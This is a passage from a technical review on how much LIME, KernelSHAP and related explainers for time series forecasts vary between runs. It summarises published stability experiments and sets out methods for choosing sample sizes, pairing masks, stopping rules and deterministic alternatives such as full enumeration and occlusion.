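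The table gives Bento and colleagues' results. A merged group of old events counts as one event. The fourth column shows how many histories had about 15 events or fewer, which is short enough for 32,000 masks to cover every combination.

| Pruning tolerance | Mean length | Median length | Short enough for exact values | Relative standard deviation over 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 182.1 | 138.5 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
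| 0.005 | 69.0 | 33 | 27.3% | 1.19 |
| 0.0075 | 58.4 | 27 | 32.7% | 1.17 |
| 0.01 | 50.0 | 23 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 32.9 | 14 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 19.7 | 9 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

A relative standard deviation of 1.71 means that the standard deviation of the scores was 1.71 times their average size. Most events in a long history have average scores near zero, which inflates this measure. The latest event contributed 0.28 to the fraud score on average, while events more than five steps back contributed around zero.

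The variance formula suggests that the absolute errors were small. A fraud score lies between 0 and 1, so the misfit s cannot exceed 0.5, and 32,000 uniform masks would give a standard deviation of at most 0.0056. This bound is only a rough guide because KernelSHAP draws its masks differently. Even so, the unpruned explanations probably identified the most important events fairly consistently.

Bento and colleagues point out that 32,000 masks are only about 10⁻³⁶ per cent of all the combinations for a history of median length, and conclude that accurate results require pruning. The percentage is a poor argument for this because, as in an opinion poll, precision depends mainly on sample size and hardly at all on the share of the population sampled, unless that share is large.

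Pruning lowers the relative standard deviation partly by merging old events whose scores are close to zero. It also lets the explainer calculate exact scores for more histories. If the reported figures are averages over all histories, and those with exact scores contributed zero, the relative standard deviation for the rest averaged about 1.9 without pruning and 3.2 at the highest tolerance. The explanations that still relied on sampling may therefore not have become any steadier, although they were for the histories that were hardest to shorten.

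Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, compared sequences of different lengths more directly. A process monitor uses the events recorded so far to predict how a case, such as a loan application, will turn out. The researchers trained a neural network and XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on each of 22 datasets. For each classifier on each dataset, they explained ten correctly predicted cases, running every explainer with ten seeds.

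To compare runs, they turned each ranking into a set of events. Starting from the highest-scoring event, they added events until the set was enough to determine the prediction, meaning that every case in the dataset with the same events in those positions received the same prediction. They then calculated the VSI, the average share of events that two runs have in common. These are some of the results for LIME:

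| Dataset | Mean events per case | Share of events selected, neural network | VSI, neural network | VSI, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic_fines_1 | 8 | 22% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| hospital_2 | 12 | 83% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| bpic2012_O_ACCEPTED | 43 | 37% | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| BPIC17_O_Accepted | 48 | 32% | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| BPIC11_f3 | 83 | 31% | 0.36 | 0.93 |

Two random sets that each contain 31 per cent of a case's events share about 31 per cent of their members, so the neural network's VSI of 0.36 in the last row is barely better than chance. The 0.92 for hospital_2 is also less impressive than it looks, because random sets of that size would have a VSI of about 0.83.

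Across the 22 datasets, the rank correlation between LIME's VSI and mean case length was −0.66 for the neural network. For XGBoost it was −0.16, which could easily be due to chance with so few datasets, especially as they come from just nine event logs. Yaacov and colleagues attribute the decline in VSI to the number of inputs. Their encoding creates one input for each combination of position and event type, so long cases with many event types have thousands of inputs, and LIME's surrogate has to estimate a coefficient for each from a limited sample.

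This doesn't explain the last row of the table, where the same cases and encoding gave a VSI of 0.36 for one classifier and 0.93 for the other. Sequence length is therefore not enough to predict how stable an explanation will be. One possible reason for the difference is that the decision trees use only a few of the inputs, leaving fewer interactions to disturb the surrogate.

Kernel SHAP followed a similar pattern where it finished. With the neural network, it ran out of memory on 12 of the 22 datasets. Of the other ten, its VSI was between 0.78 and 1.00 on the seven that averaged fewer than 20 events per case, and between 0.23 and 0.34 on the three that averaged more than 40.

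Yaacov and colleagues' explainer scored between 0.70 and 1.00 with the neural network, partly because it looks for causes among the training cases, which are the same in every run, and adds only 100 randomly generated ones. The traffic fines data has about 104,000 training cases, so almost none of the evidence changes between runs. LIME would also give similar explanations from run to run if it reused nearly all its masks.

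### Changing the background data

The studies above changed the explainer's seed, whereas *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) changed the background data. Its explainer groups related variables and cuts each group's timeline where the distribution of its values shifts, so one piece might be the price of gold over the last five days. Kim and Park took one window from each of four datasets (phone motion sensors, an electricity transformer, heart recordings and the S&P 500 share index), explained each window with ten different background sets, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting explanations.

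GroupSegment-SHAP gave similar attributions throughout, while Kernel SHAP was the most sensitive to the change. TimeSHAP's stability depended on the dataset. Kim and Park present these results only in a chart, without printed values. One window per dataset is also too few to show how often an explainer would be unstable.

The number of pieces may explain much of the difference. A window of the transformer data contains 672 readings, which GroupSegment-SHAP combines into about 24 pieces on average, so it has far fewer scores to estimate from the same number of model evaluations.

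The test was probably also mild. The background data only supplies an average value for each variable, which replaces the hidden readings. In the main experiments, this average covers up to 3,000 training samples. If the ten background sets were of similar size, the replacement values would hardly have changed.

GroupSegment-SHAP also has several random steps that this test did not vary. It estimates relationships between variables from a random subsample, and it decides whether a shift is significant by comparing it with 50 random rearrangements of the data. A borderline shift could count as significant in one run but not the next, so the explainer would cut the window in different places. This cannot happen in TS-MULE.

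### Rankings and distances in tabular data

Hwang and colleagues ran the most careful of these experiments, although they used tables instead of time series. They trained five types of model on each of their four main datasets, which cover income, diabetes, loan default and credit risk. They explained every prediction five times, each time with a different draw of 100 background rows. Three of the datasets have at most ten features, so for these Kernel SHAP used every mask and only the background rows changed between runs.

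The explanations looked stable when compared by distance, since the share of pairs of runs that differed by more than the reference distance rounded to zero for every dataset and model. The rankings looked less stable. The table shows the results for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, with randomly drawn background rows.

| Dataset | People explained | Top-three set differs between two runs | Top feature differs between two runs | Top feature differs somewhere in five runs |
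|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 9,192 | 24% | not reported | not reported |
| German Credit | 198 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

Hwang and colleagues describe the third column as the share of pairs above their Mallows threshold. Replacing even one of the three features puts a pair above the threshold, so the column shows how often the top three changed.

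The reference distance, however, is very loose. For the ten features of Give Me Some Credit, its formula gives a minimum of about 0.125. Explanations based on 100 random rows differed from those based on the full training data by only 0.006 to 0.010 on average, so the runs could have varied several times as much and still passed.

Many of the scores were close together, so small differences were enough to change the rankings. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this is one reason confident predictions did not always have stable explanations. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, rankings for predictions above 90 per cent or below 10 per cent were sometimes less stable than for predictions near 50 per cent.

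The refused loan applicant whose two explanations had no reasons in common was an extreme case. The model gave this applicant a 94 per cent probability of being a bad credit risk. No feature reached the top three in more than three of the five runs, and credit history ranked anywhere from 3rd to 11th. But for the median applicant in the same dataset, three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs. A lender can still expect some applicants like the first, but could not identify them from a single run.

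#### More rows and better-chosen rows

A larger background set made the rankings more stable. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three sets fell from 49 to 19 per cent when the background set grew from 100 to 1,600 rows. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training rows reduced the share to almost zero, as expected, because the explainer then chose neither rows nor masks at random.

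On German Credit, by contrast, the top three features changed in about 9 to 13 per cent of pairs for the two neural networks, even with all 790 training rows. With 16 features, the explainer still had to sample its masks. The random choice of masks is the most likely cause, since the rows no longer changed. This result is the closest the study comes to isolating the kind of variation found in TS-MULE.

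Another test used a heart arrhythmia dataset with 278 features. Each run used at most 1,024 masks and new background rows, and the explainer kept only ten features per run. Two runs typically shared about half of their ten features, and the set of top three features differed in 78 to 84 per cent of pairs of runs.

Hwang and colleagues also tried Compress Then Explain (CTE), which selects 100 rows that together resemble the full training data. On Give Me Some Credit, the top feature changed in 32.0 per cent of pairs with CTE, compared with 42.9 per cent with random rows. On German Credit and Diabetes, it changed slightly more often with CTE than with random rows.

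#### Stable explanations from K-Means

K-Means, which replaces the training data with a small number of cluster centres, gave much more repeatable results, but its explanations were further from the reference explanations based on the full training data. On Give Me Some Credit, their average distance from the reference was 0.026 to 0.051, three to eight times the distance for random rows. For a decision tree, 89 per cent of the K-Means explanations had a different top three features from the reference, compared with 6 per cent for random rows and 16 per cent for CTE.

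This happens because a model's output for an average input can differ from its average output. Suppose a forecast of electricity demand rises by 5 megawatts when the temperature is above 30 degrees. If a cluster combines 90 days at 20 degrees with 10 days at 35, the original days add an average of 0.5 megawatts to the forecast. The cluster's centre is 21.5 degrees, which the software rounds to 20, the nearest observed value, so the centre adds nothing. The explanation will be off by the same 0.5 megawatts each time the clustering produces that centre.

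The agreement between K-Means runs is misleading for most users, who want to know how a prediction differs from what the model would return for typical data. K-Means explanations estimate a different target value because they compare the prediction with cluster centres, so they are arguably correct only for someone who wants that comparison.

### How far the tabular results apply to time series

The percentages from tabular data should not be applied to a forecaster, because they depend on the number of features, how close the scores are and the model. In both settings, though, a small error changes the ranking whenever two scores are close. A window with dozens of segments is likely to have more close scores than a table with ten features, so its ranking should be less stable for the same error. In this respect, the arrhythmia data is a better guide to a long window than the four main datasets.

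Background rows are not a source of variation in TS-MULE or TimeSHAP, because their usual replacement values are not drawn at random. But the results are relevant to anyone who explains a forecaster using Kernel SHAP with a random sample of past windows as the background.

Background sampling can cause variation even for an additive model, where mask sampling causes none. If the forecast rises by a fixed amount b for each unit of a reading x, the attribution of that reading is

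φ = b · ( x − average of the reading in the background data )

and a new set of background windows changes the average. Suppose demand rises by 10 megawatts per degree and the temperature varies with a standard deviation of 8 degrees. The average over 100 independent windows then has a standard deviation of 0.8 degrees, which gives the attribution a standard deviation of 8 megawatts. With 1,600 windows, it would be 2 megawatts.

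Windows from a time series are often not independent, and this makes the problem worse. A hundred overlapping windows from one week in January contain little information about the temperature in the rest of the year. If each run drew its windows from a different week, the average would vary almost as much as the weekly temperature, no matter how many windows it included. Hwang and colleagues sampled separate people from a table, so their results do not show this effect.

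Filling hidden segments with values from other series can also create jumps where they meet visible segments. Replacement values in a table can also clash with other features, such as a very high income for a student, but in a time series this can happen at every boundary. Hwang and colleagues tried a possible remedy on the diabetes data, a Shapley method that accounts for relationships between features when it fills in hidden values. The top three were identical in 83.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 77.0 per cent for ordinary Kernel SHAP. However, the two methods used different sampling settings, which may explain the improvement instead.

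### Whether the explainer or the model varies more

When a company regularly retrains its forecaster, explanations can vary with both the model's seed and the explainer's seed, and the studies seem to disagree about which matters more. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, found that the model seed mattered far more. For each of four online courses, Swamy trained five recurrent networks with different seeds to predict from weekly activity data whether students would pass, then explained the predictions for 100 students. Networks for the same course were about equally accurate, but the time spent on videos in week 10 received a score of 0.00 for one network and 0.34 for another. Explaining a single network with five explainer seeds changed the scores much less, and for two courses hardly at all.

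That result is for the contrastive explanation method, which searches for the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction. The method does not draw masks, so its low sensitivity to the explainer seed is as expected. When Swamy repeated the experiment with LIME and SHAP and added two smaller courses, both seeds caused considerable variation. LIME varied the most, which Swamy attributes to LIME's default of selecting only ten features.

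Swamy also tried to make the models more consistent by including adversarial examples in their training, which are inputs with small changes designed to mislead the model. The contrastive explanations varied less between retrained models in some courses, but the method did not reliably reduce the variation in LIME or SHAP explanations and sometimes increased it.

Differences between retrained models can affect whether people trust them. Swamy showed 15 education experts pairs of explanations about the same student, supposedly from two equally accurate models. The more the explanations differed, the fewer models the experts trusted. When the same conflicting reasons came from two teaching assistants, trust changed little.

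Hwang and colleagues found that the main source of disagreement depended on the dataset. Retraining usually caused more disagreement than the explainer on German Credit and Diabetes, which have 790 and 313 training rows, while the explainer caused more on the other two datasets, which have at least 36,000 each. A plausible reason is that equally accurate models can differ more when the dataset is small.

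These findings are compatible, because the explainer's share of the variation depends on how much computation it uses. In the earlier example of five retrained models, the explainer contributed a standard deviation of 0.30 to a score, and retraining contributed 0.20. With four times as many masks and the same data and models, the explainer's standard deviation would fall to 0.15, and retraining would become the larger source.

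The diabetes results show the same thing with real data. With 100 background rows, both the explainer and retraining contributed to the disagreement. With all 313 rows, the top three almost never changed between explainer runs, so nearly all the remaining disagreement would come from retraining. On Give Me Some Credit, the explainer was the larger source with 100 rows, but it might not be with 1,600.

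A claim that one source of variation dominates therefore needs to state the number of masks and background rows. Which sources matter also depends on what the explanation is for. Someone defending a forecast a saved model has already made can ignore variation from retraining, since no other model produced that forecast. But a claim that temperature drives electricity demand needs to hold across retrained models, and using more masks will not help if the explanations differ between those models.

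## How many samples to draw, and how to draw them

Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving the error takes four times as many forecasts. A short trial is enough to estimate how many masks a particular explanation needs. The choice of masks also matters, because for some models a few dozen well-chosen masks give exact scores that thousands of random ones only approximate.

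### Estimating the sample size from a pilot

Start with about ten runs of m masks each, using different seeds. For two segments whose order matters, calculate the standard deviation τ of the difference between their scores. Then choose the smallest gap g worth resolving and an acceptable chance of getting the order wrong. The normal distribution turns that chance into a multiplier z, which is 2.33 for 1 per cent. The required number of masks is

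n = m · (zτ/g)²

In the four-segment example with 25 masks, τ is 0.424 for segments 2 and 3, whose target values differ by 0.5. This gives n = 25 × (2.33 × 0.424 / 0.5)², or about 98 masks. A gap of 0.05 would take about 9,800. Four segments allow only 16 distinct masks, so nobody would draw 98 in practice, but a window with more segments and the same τ and g would need that many.

The gap g should come from the purpose of the explanation, not from the pilot. If two segments are tied, the gap in the pilot is just noise, and a rule based on it will keep increasing the number of samples. An electricity company that plans in steps of 5 megawatts, for example, can report scores of 40 and 41 as equal.

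This estimate of n is only a rough guide. With ten pilot runs, the true standard deviation may be 0.69 to 1.83 times the measured one, so the required n may be from half to 3.3 times the estimate. Each pilot run also needs several times as many masks as there are segments, or its extra variance will inflate the estimate. Checking ten pairs of segments with a total error of 1 per cent allows 0.1 per cent for each pair, which raises z to 3.09 and n by about three quarters.

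### Several short runs or one long run

The pilot runs can be averaged into the final result, because averaging ten runs of 100 masks gives about the same variance as one run of 1,000. Each short run has variance 4s²/100, and averaging ten of them divides this by ten. This doesn't hold if the runs are too short. With 70 segments, a run of 100 masks has over three times the variance that the formula predicts, and the average of ten such runs exceeds its predicted variance by the same factor. A single run of 1,000 masks has only slightly more variance than predicted.

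Averaging short runs also fails when the surrogate has a penalty, which pulls the scores towards zero. If the penalty λ is 1 and the average kernel weight is 0.01, the formula of Zhao and colleagues gives the data a share of 33 per cent with 100 masks and 83 per cent with 1,000. Averaging ten runs of 100 masks therefore gives scores about a third of their proper size, because averaging reduces the random errors but not the shrinkage, which is the same in every run.

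Feature selection causes a similar problem. When the explainer keeps only two of the four segments in the example, segment 2 gets a score of zero in about a fifth of the 25-mask runs. Its score averages about 1.7 over many such runs, while one long run would give 2.

Fitting one surrogate to the saved masks and forecasts from all runs avoids these problems, because it gives the same fit as one long run. Fitting each run separately still shows how much the scores vary.

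### Rules for when to stop

Three methods published in 2020 and 2021 build this kind of calculation into the explainer.

#### Credible intervals

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*. These methods treat the surrogate's misfit as random noise and return each score with a range. With the same kernel, the central scores equal those of LIME or KernelSHAP.

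The user runs a pilot of S samples and chooses W, how far a 95 per cent interval may extend. The number of further samples is

G = 4s² / ( w̄ · (W/1.96)² ) − S

where s² is the average squared misfit, with each sample multiplied by its kernel weight, and w̄ is the average weight. When all weights are 1, this is the 4s²/n formula solved for n. In the four-segment example, W = 0.1 requires 864 samples in total. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in the formula it is the distance from the score to one end. A total width of 0.1 would take four times as many samples.

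In tests on two tabular datasets and several classes of images, BayesLIME intervals computed from 100 samples contained the score from a 10,000-sample run 91 to 97 per cent of the time. For BayesSHAP, the range was 88 to 98 per cent. The ideal is 95 per cent.

The required sample size varied widely between inputs. For images of a handwritten 4, it ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting and reached 20,000 at stricter ones. A single default sample size therefore uses more forecasts than necessary for some inputs and too few for others.

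The formula uses only the average weight, so it does not account for cases where a few samples have nearly all the weight. With 20 segments and the Euclidean kernel at σ = 1, 1,000 masks provide about as much information as 21 equally weighted ones. If the misfit is similar for all masks, the formula understates the variance by a factor of nearly 50. The tests used default kernels, so they do not rule out this problem at narrower widths.

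Slack and colleagues also proposed focused sampling, which more often selects candidates whose outputs the surrogate is least certain about. On photographs of French bulldogs, it levelled off within a few hundred model calls, compared with over 1,000 for random sampling. Selecting some masks more often without correcting their weights can change the target values, although a check in the paper's appendix found no such shift. They also report a 53 per cent improvement in stability, but this compares explanations of similar inputs, so it is weak evidence about stability across reruns.

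*Time Interpret* (Enguehard, 2023) describes a library for explaining time series models that includes both Bayesian explainers, so analysts can compute these intervals for a PyTorch forecaster without programming them. But the intervals apply to individual scores, and Hwang and colleagues point out that the original evaluation does not address disagreement between rankings.

#### A convergence check for KernelSHAP

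Covert and Lee estimate the error while KernelSHAP is running. They divide the samples into batches of size m, compute scores from each batch, and measure how much the scores vary between batches. The variance of the full estimate from n samples is about m/n times the variance between batches. Sampling stops when the largest standard deviation of any score's full estimate falls below a fraction t of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

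Suppose the scores range from −1 to 4 and t is 0.01, so the limit is 0.05. If the largest standard deviation among scores estimated from batches of 500 samples is 0.20, it falls to 0.20 × √(500/10,000), or 0.045, for the estimate from all 10,000 samples. This is below the limit, so the run can stop. The same scaling predicts how many samples a run will need. In Covert and Lee's tests, early predictions were too high on average but improved as the run went on.

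The limit depends on the full range of the scores, which may have little relation to the gap between the segments being compared. In the four-segment example, t = 0.01 requires about 7,700 KernelSHAP samples, although about 180 are enough to rank segments 2 and 3 correctly in 99 per cent of runs. If one segment has a score of 100 and two others have scores of 2.0 and 2.5, the same setting allows a standard deviation of nearly 1, so the order of the two small scores still depends largely on chance.

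When Covert and Lee published the check, the 1/√n law for KernelSHAP was a conjecture supported by experiments. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved it and derived a formula for the variance. They compared the formula with 1,000 repeated runs on a four-feature function and found it already accurate with 256 samples.

#### S-LIME

Zhou and colleagues designed S-LIME for explanations that show only a few features. Each time the algorithm is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates using the test described earlier. If a repeated run would probably pick the same one, the algorithm continues. Otherwise it calculates a new sample size,

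n′ = n · (z_α / z_p)²

where z_α is the required number of standard deviations between the candidates and z_p is the observed number. For example, if the test requires 1.64 and the first 1,000 samples give 0.8, S-LIME increases the sample to about 4,200 and starts the selection again. A cap on n′ stops it from running indefinitely when two features are tied.

On the breast cancer data, 100 LIME runs on one record agreed on only three of the five features. S-LIME, with a cap of 10,000 samples, chose the same top four in all 20 runs. The fifth still changed because two features had nearly equal effects.

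In a second experiment, more relevant to time series, Zhou and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict sepsis from 24 hourly records of 25 variables, giving the explainer 600 features. They explained the predictions for 50 patients 20 times each. The table shows the average agreement between runs, measured as 1 minus the Jaccard distance.

| Features compared | LIME, 1,000 samples | S-LIME, up to 100,000 samples |
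|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Top 4 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Top 5 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

S-LIME could use up to 100 times as many samples as LIME, so the table mainly shows that LIME's 1,000 samples were far too few for 600 features. Measuring how much the test itself contributes would require comparing the two methods with the same total number of samples.

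Feature selection can vary between runs even when the model is exactly linear. Zhou and colleagues applied Lasso to the function x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, with 1,000 samples and no noise. In about 20 per cent of runs, Lasso selected x₃ before x₂ because chance correlations with x₁ affected the choice. An ordinary fit with all three features would have returned the exact coefficients every time.

### Pairing each mask with its complement

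The complement of a mask keeps what the mask hides and hides what it keeps. Covert and Lee proposed evaluating each random mask together with its complement, which cancels the effect of interactions between two segments. In the four-segment example, the difference between the two forecasts is

f(z) − f(1 − z) = 4(2z₁ − 1) + 2(2z₂ − 1) + 1.5(2z₃ − 1) + 1.5(2z₄ − 1)

The product z₃z₄ has disappeared because z₃z₄ − (1 − z₃)(1 − z₄) equals z₃ + z₄ − 1. Each pair therefore gives an exact equation in the four scores, and four independent pairs determine them:

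| Segments kept | Forecast | Segments kept in the complement | Forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2, 3, 4 | 15 | −1 |
| 2 | 12 | 1, 3, 4 | 17 | −5 |
| 3 | 10 | 1, 2, 4 | 16 | −6 |
| 4 | 10 | 1, 2, 3 | 16 | −6 |

In each row, the difference is the score of the segment kept alone minus the sum of the other three scores. Adding the rows shows that the four scores sum to 9, which makes the individual scores 4, 2, 1.5 and 1.5. These eight forecasts give the exact answer, as would any other four independent pairs. The lopsided samples A and B from the discussion of seeds are complements of each other, so their scores of 3 and 0 for segment 3 average to the correct 1.5.

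Mayer and Wüthrich proved the general result for KernelSHAP. If no interaction involves more than two of the d features, KernelSHAP can compute exact Shapley values from the forecasts for d − 1 independent masks and their complements, plus the all-kept and all-hidden forecasts. For 20 segments, that makes 40 forecasts. A surrogate with a separate term for each pair of segments would have 211 coefficients and need at least that many forecasts.

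This also lets us test for more complicated interactions with little computation, by comparing the scores from two different sets of pairs. If the scores differ by more than rounding error, some interaction involves at least three segments.

#### What remains with three-way interactions

Pairing only partly cancels an interaction among three segments. Suppose the forecast contains 3z₂z₃z₄ instead of 3z₃z₄. With n uniform masks, each score has a standard deviation of 1.5/√n without pairing and 1.06/√n with the same number of forecasts in pairs. Pairing halves the variance, but more samples are still needed.

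Pairing can make the estimate worse, because n forecasts then contain only n/2 independent draws. Under uniform masks, the variance doubles if the misfit always has opposite signs on a mask and its complement, because their contributions to the estimate's error don't cancel. Mayer and Wüthrich's proof that pairing never increases the variance compares n pairs with n single masks, which gives the paired method twice as many forecasts.

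Covert and Lee compared ordinary KernelSHAP with the paired version by explaining 100 predictions on each of four datasets and counting the samples each version needed to reach the same accuracy. The ordinary version needed 7 to 14 times as many samples for three models based on decision trees, and 2.5 times as many for a logistic regression on gene data.

LIME's kernel weights prevent this cancellation because a mask and its complement usually get different weights. With 20 segments and the Euclidean kernel at σ = 1, a mask that hides one segment has about 66 million times the weight of its complement. Pairing masks with their complements therefore suits KernelSHAP or an unweighted fit, and the scores are exact only if the surrogate has no penalty.

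#### Pairing orders

Permutation SHAP uses the same idea by going through each order of features forwards and backwards. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that a single order and its reverse give exact Shapley values when interactions involve at most two features. When the model is a sum of separate parts, permutation SHAP also keeps interactions in one part from disturbing the scores in another. For example, an interaction among segments 3, 4 and 5 does not disturb the scores of segments 1 and 2, whereas in KernelSHAP it does.

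In one five-feature example, the first two features formed a separate part of the model with no complicated interactions. Using one feature order and its reverse gave the exact score of −0.8153 for the first feature, while paired KernelSHAP gave −0.8593 with 100 random samples. But the same two orders gave −1.55 instead of −1.11 for the third feature. On a ten-feature function without separate parts, paired KernelSHAP had lower variance for the same number of model calls. Which explainer is more efficient therefore depends on how the model combines its inputs.

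### Avoiding repeats and choosing mask sizes

Drawing masks without replacement avoids repeating forecasts. For an unweighted fit with n masks and d segments, it multiplies the variance by about 1 − n/2ᵈ, so the benefit depends on the share of possible masks sampled. With ten segments, there are 1,024 possible masks. A thousand draws with replacement would include only about 640 different ones, while a thousand without replacement would cover nearly all of them and remove about 98 per cent of the variance. With 20 segments, a thousand masks are about 0.1 per cent of the total, and the improvement is negligible.

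KernelSHAP can benefit more because it draws some masks far more often than others. With 20 segments, about 30 per cent of its draws are of the 40 masks that keep or hide a single segment. In a run of 1,000 draws, each of these masks appears about seven times. Evaluating each one only once, with the correct weight, frees about 260 forecasts for other masks.

Leverage-score sampling, which Hwang and colleagues credit to Musco and Witter (2025), changes how often each size of mask appears. A mask's leverage measures how strongly its forecast can affect the fitted scores. In the KernelSHAP regression, a mask that keeps k of d segments has leverage 1/C(d, k). There are C(d, k) masks of that size, so each size has the same total leverage. The explainer therefore picks a size from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability and then a random mask of that size. It weights each sample in proportion to 1/(k(d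 − k)) so that the regression still targets the Shapley values.

With 20 segments, leverage-score sampling reduces the share of draws that go to masks keeping or hiding only one segment from 30 per cent to about 11 per cent, which leaves more for masks of intermediate size. In the four-segment example it makes little difference, lowering the variance of segment 1's score by about 9 per cent and raising that of segment 3's by about 1 per cent. Hwang and colleagues did not test leverage-score sampling, so their results do not show how often its rankings change between runs.

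### Choosing the background data

When replacement values come from background data, the model has to run once for every combination of mask and background row. The 24-hour experiment by Hwang and colleagues used 1,024 masks and 100 background rows for each of 9,000 people, which required about 920 million model evaluations. A smaller background set that gave the same accuracy would free computing time for more masks.

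Compress Then Explain, a 2025 method, is designed to provide such a set, but it did not reliably stabilise the rankings in the repeated runs. Hwang and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, which divides the training data into five groups by the model's prediction and takes 20 rows from each, but it did not reliably stabilise them either. Compression can also depend on a random seed.

### Settings that make explanations steadier at a price

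#### Fewer segments

Merging segments removes any interaction between them. Merging segments 3 and 4 in the example makes the forecast 10 + 4z₁ + 2z₂ + 3z₃₄. This is additive, so the scores no longer vary between runs, though the explanation loses some detail. Merging segments 2 and 3 instead would lose detail without reducing the misfit, because the interaction with segment 4 would remain.

Fewer segments also make it easier to cover all the masks. TimeSHAP's pruning merges only the oldest part of a sequence, where detail is often least useful.

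#### A wider kernel

*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) examines how kernel width affects the stability of LIME's coefficients and how well the surrogate fits the model nearby. On a one-dimensional curve, a wider kernel raised the stability index CSI but lowered R². The user therefore sets a minimum R², such as 0.9, and OptiLIME searches for the widest kernel that reaches it. In the paper's illustration, the search tried 20 random widths and then refined the choice 40 times, so a single explanation took at least 60 LIME runs.

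Widening the kernel changes the values being estimated as well as the variance. In the four-segment example, going from σ = 1 to equal weights makes the ranking of segments 2 and 3 more repeatable but also reverses it. OptiLIME produced different widths for the two patients in its medical example. Scores are hard to compare between windows if each window has its own kernel, because some of the difference may come from the width.

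#### A stronger penalty or prior

Visani and colleagues argue that LIME should not use a penalty, because the model's outputs contain no noise for it to suppress. They show that the default penalty severely distorts the coefficients when the kernel is narrow. But when the masks are chosen at random, the misfit acts like noise, so removing the penalty can increase the variation in small samples. Drawing enough masks makes the penalty unimportant, which avoids having to choose between distorted coefficients and greater variation.

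BayLIME, a method by Zhao and colleagues, pulls the scores towards a prior guess, which may come from another explainer. If the prior and the data have equal influence, the standard deviation between runs halves. But an error of 2 in the prior then adds the same error of 1 to every run, so rerunning the explainer will not reveal it.

### Choosing a method

How many samples to draw, and how to draw them, depends mainly on the number of segments and the time each forecast takes. Eleven segments give 2,048 possible masks, and running them all takes about 20 seconds at 10 milliseconds per forecast. Zhao and colleagues could run only about 100 samples in 20 seconds with a large image classifier. At that speed, 2,048 masks would take nearly seven minutes.

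| Segments | Several thousand forecasts affordable | About a hundred forecasts affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 11 | Evaluate every mask | Every mask for up to six segments; otherwise complement pairs, with a second set of pairs as a check |
| 12 to 40 | Paired KernelSHAP, with the sample size from a pilot | One or more feature orders with their reverses, or fewer segments |
| Hundreds | Merge or prune segments first; use S-LIME if only the top few matter | Merge down to about ten segments |

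The boundaries are approximate. A nearly additive forecaster with 40 segments may need fewer samples than one with 15 segments that interact strongly, and the pilot will show whether it does.

A Shapley explainer only needs a function that turns a mask into a forecast, so an analyst can keep TS-MULE's segments and replacement values and use the explainer to choose the masks and fit the scores. This generally changes the values being estimated, so differences from earlier TS-MULE scores should not be attributed to reduced noise alone.

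## Methods that give the same answer every time

More samples and better-chosen masks reduce the variation between runs. An explainer that draws nothing at random gives the same scores on every run, apart from tiny rounding differences that a GPU can cause. Several deterministic methods exist for time series, but their scores for the same forecast can differ from one method to another.

### Evaluating every mask

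The most direct method is to run the forecaster on every mask. A 24-step window split into six segments has only 64 masks, so sampling is unnecessary. At 10 milliseconds per forecast, all 64 take less than a second. Twelve segments have 4,096 masks, which take 41 seconds. With 48 segments (two variables with 24 single steps each, for example), there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ masks, which would take about 89,000 years at the same speed.

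With a complete set of forecasts, you can calculate the exact values that any masking-based explainer estimates. The same 64 numbers give Shapley values, an equal-weight linear fit, a kernel-weighted fit and the interactions between segments. In the four-segment example, the forecast is 10 with everything hidden, 10 with only segment 3 visible, 10 with only segment 4 visible and 13 with both visible. The interaction between segments 3 and 4 is therefore 13 − 10 − 10 + 10 = 3, which the four attributions alone would not show.

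In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Time Series Forecasting*, Zhang (2024) applies full enumeration to forecasting models with a method called ShapTime. It divides the data into n equal periods, drops any leftover steps from the oldest end, and calculates each period's Shapley value from all 2ⁿ combinations. Zhang recommends no more than 10 or 11 periods. ShapTime explains the average of the model's outputs.

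ShapTime removes the hidden periods and joins the remaining ones, so it uses no replacement values. For example, if a series has four periods and periods 2 and 3 are hidden, period 4 directly follows period 1. The model must therefore accept shorter inputs, and the join can create a jump that is not in the original series.

The averaging may cause a bigger problem. Zhang's pseudocode divides the sum of the outputs by the number of input rows, which suggests that the model returns one output per row. If each output depends only on its own row, the value of a combination is the average output over the periods in it. Suppose two periods have average outputs of 10 and 20, and the empty combination counts as 0. Together they average 15, which gives Shapley values of 2.5 and 12.5. The second period scores higher because its outputs were higher, even if no later forecast depends on that period.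 TS-MULE avoids this by masking a single window and recording one forecast.

### Hiding one segment at a time

Occlusion, which Captum calls feature ablation, hides one segment at a time and records how much the forecast falls. It needs d + 1 forecasts for d segments. In the four-segment example, it uses the same masks as sample A from the discussion of seeds, so the scores are again 4, 2, 3 and 3.

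These scores rank segment 3 above segment 2, while the Shapley values rank it below, at 1.5 compared with 2. The scores also add up to 12, although the whole window raises the forecast by only 9. Hiding either segment 3 or segment 4 removes the entire interaction, so occlusion counts it twice.

It makes the opposite mistake when either segment 3 or segment 4 is enough to raise the forecast by 3. Hiding just one of them then changes nothing, so both score 0.

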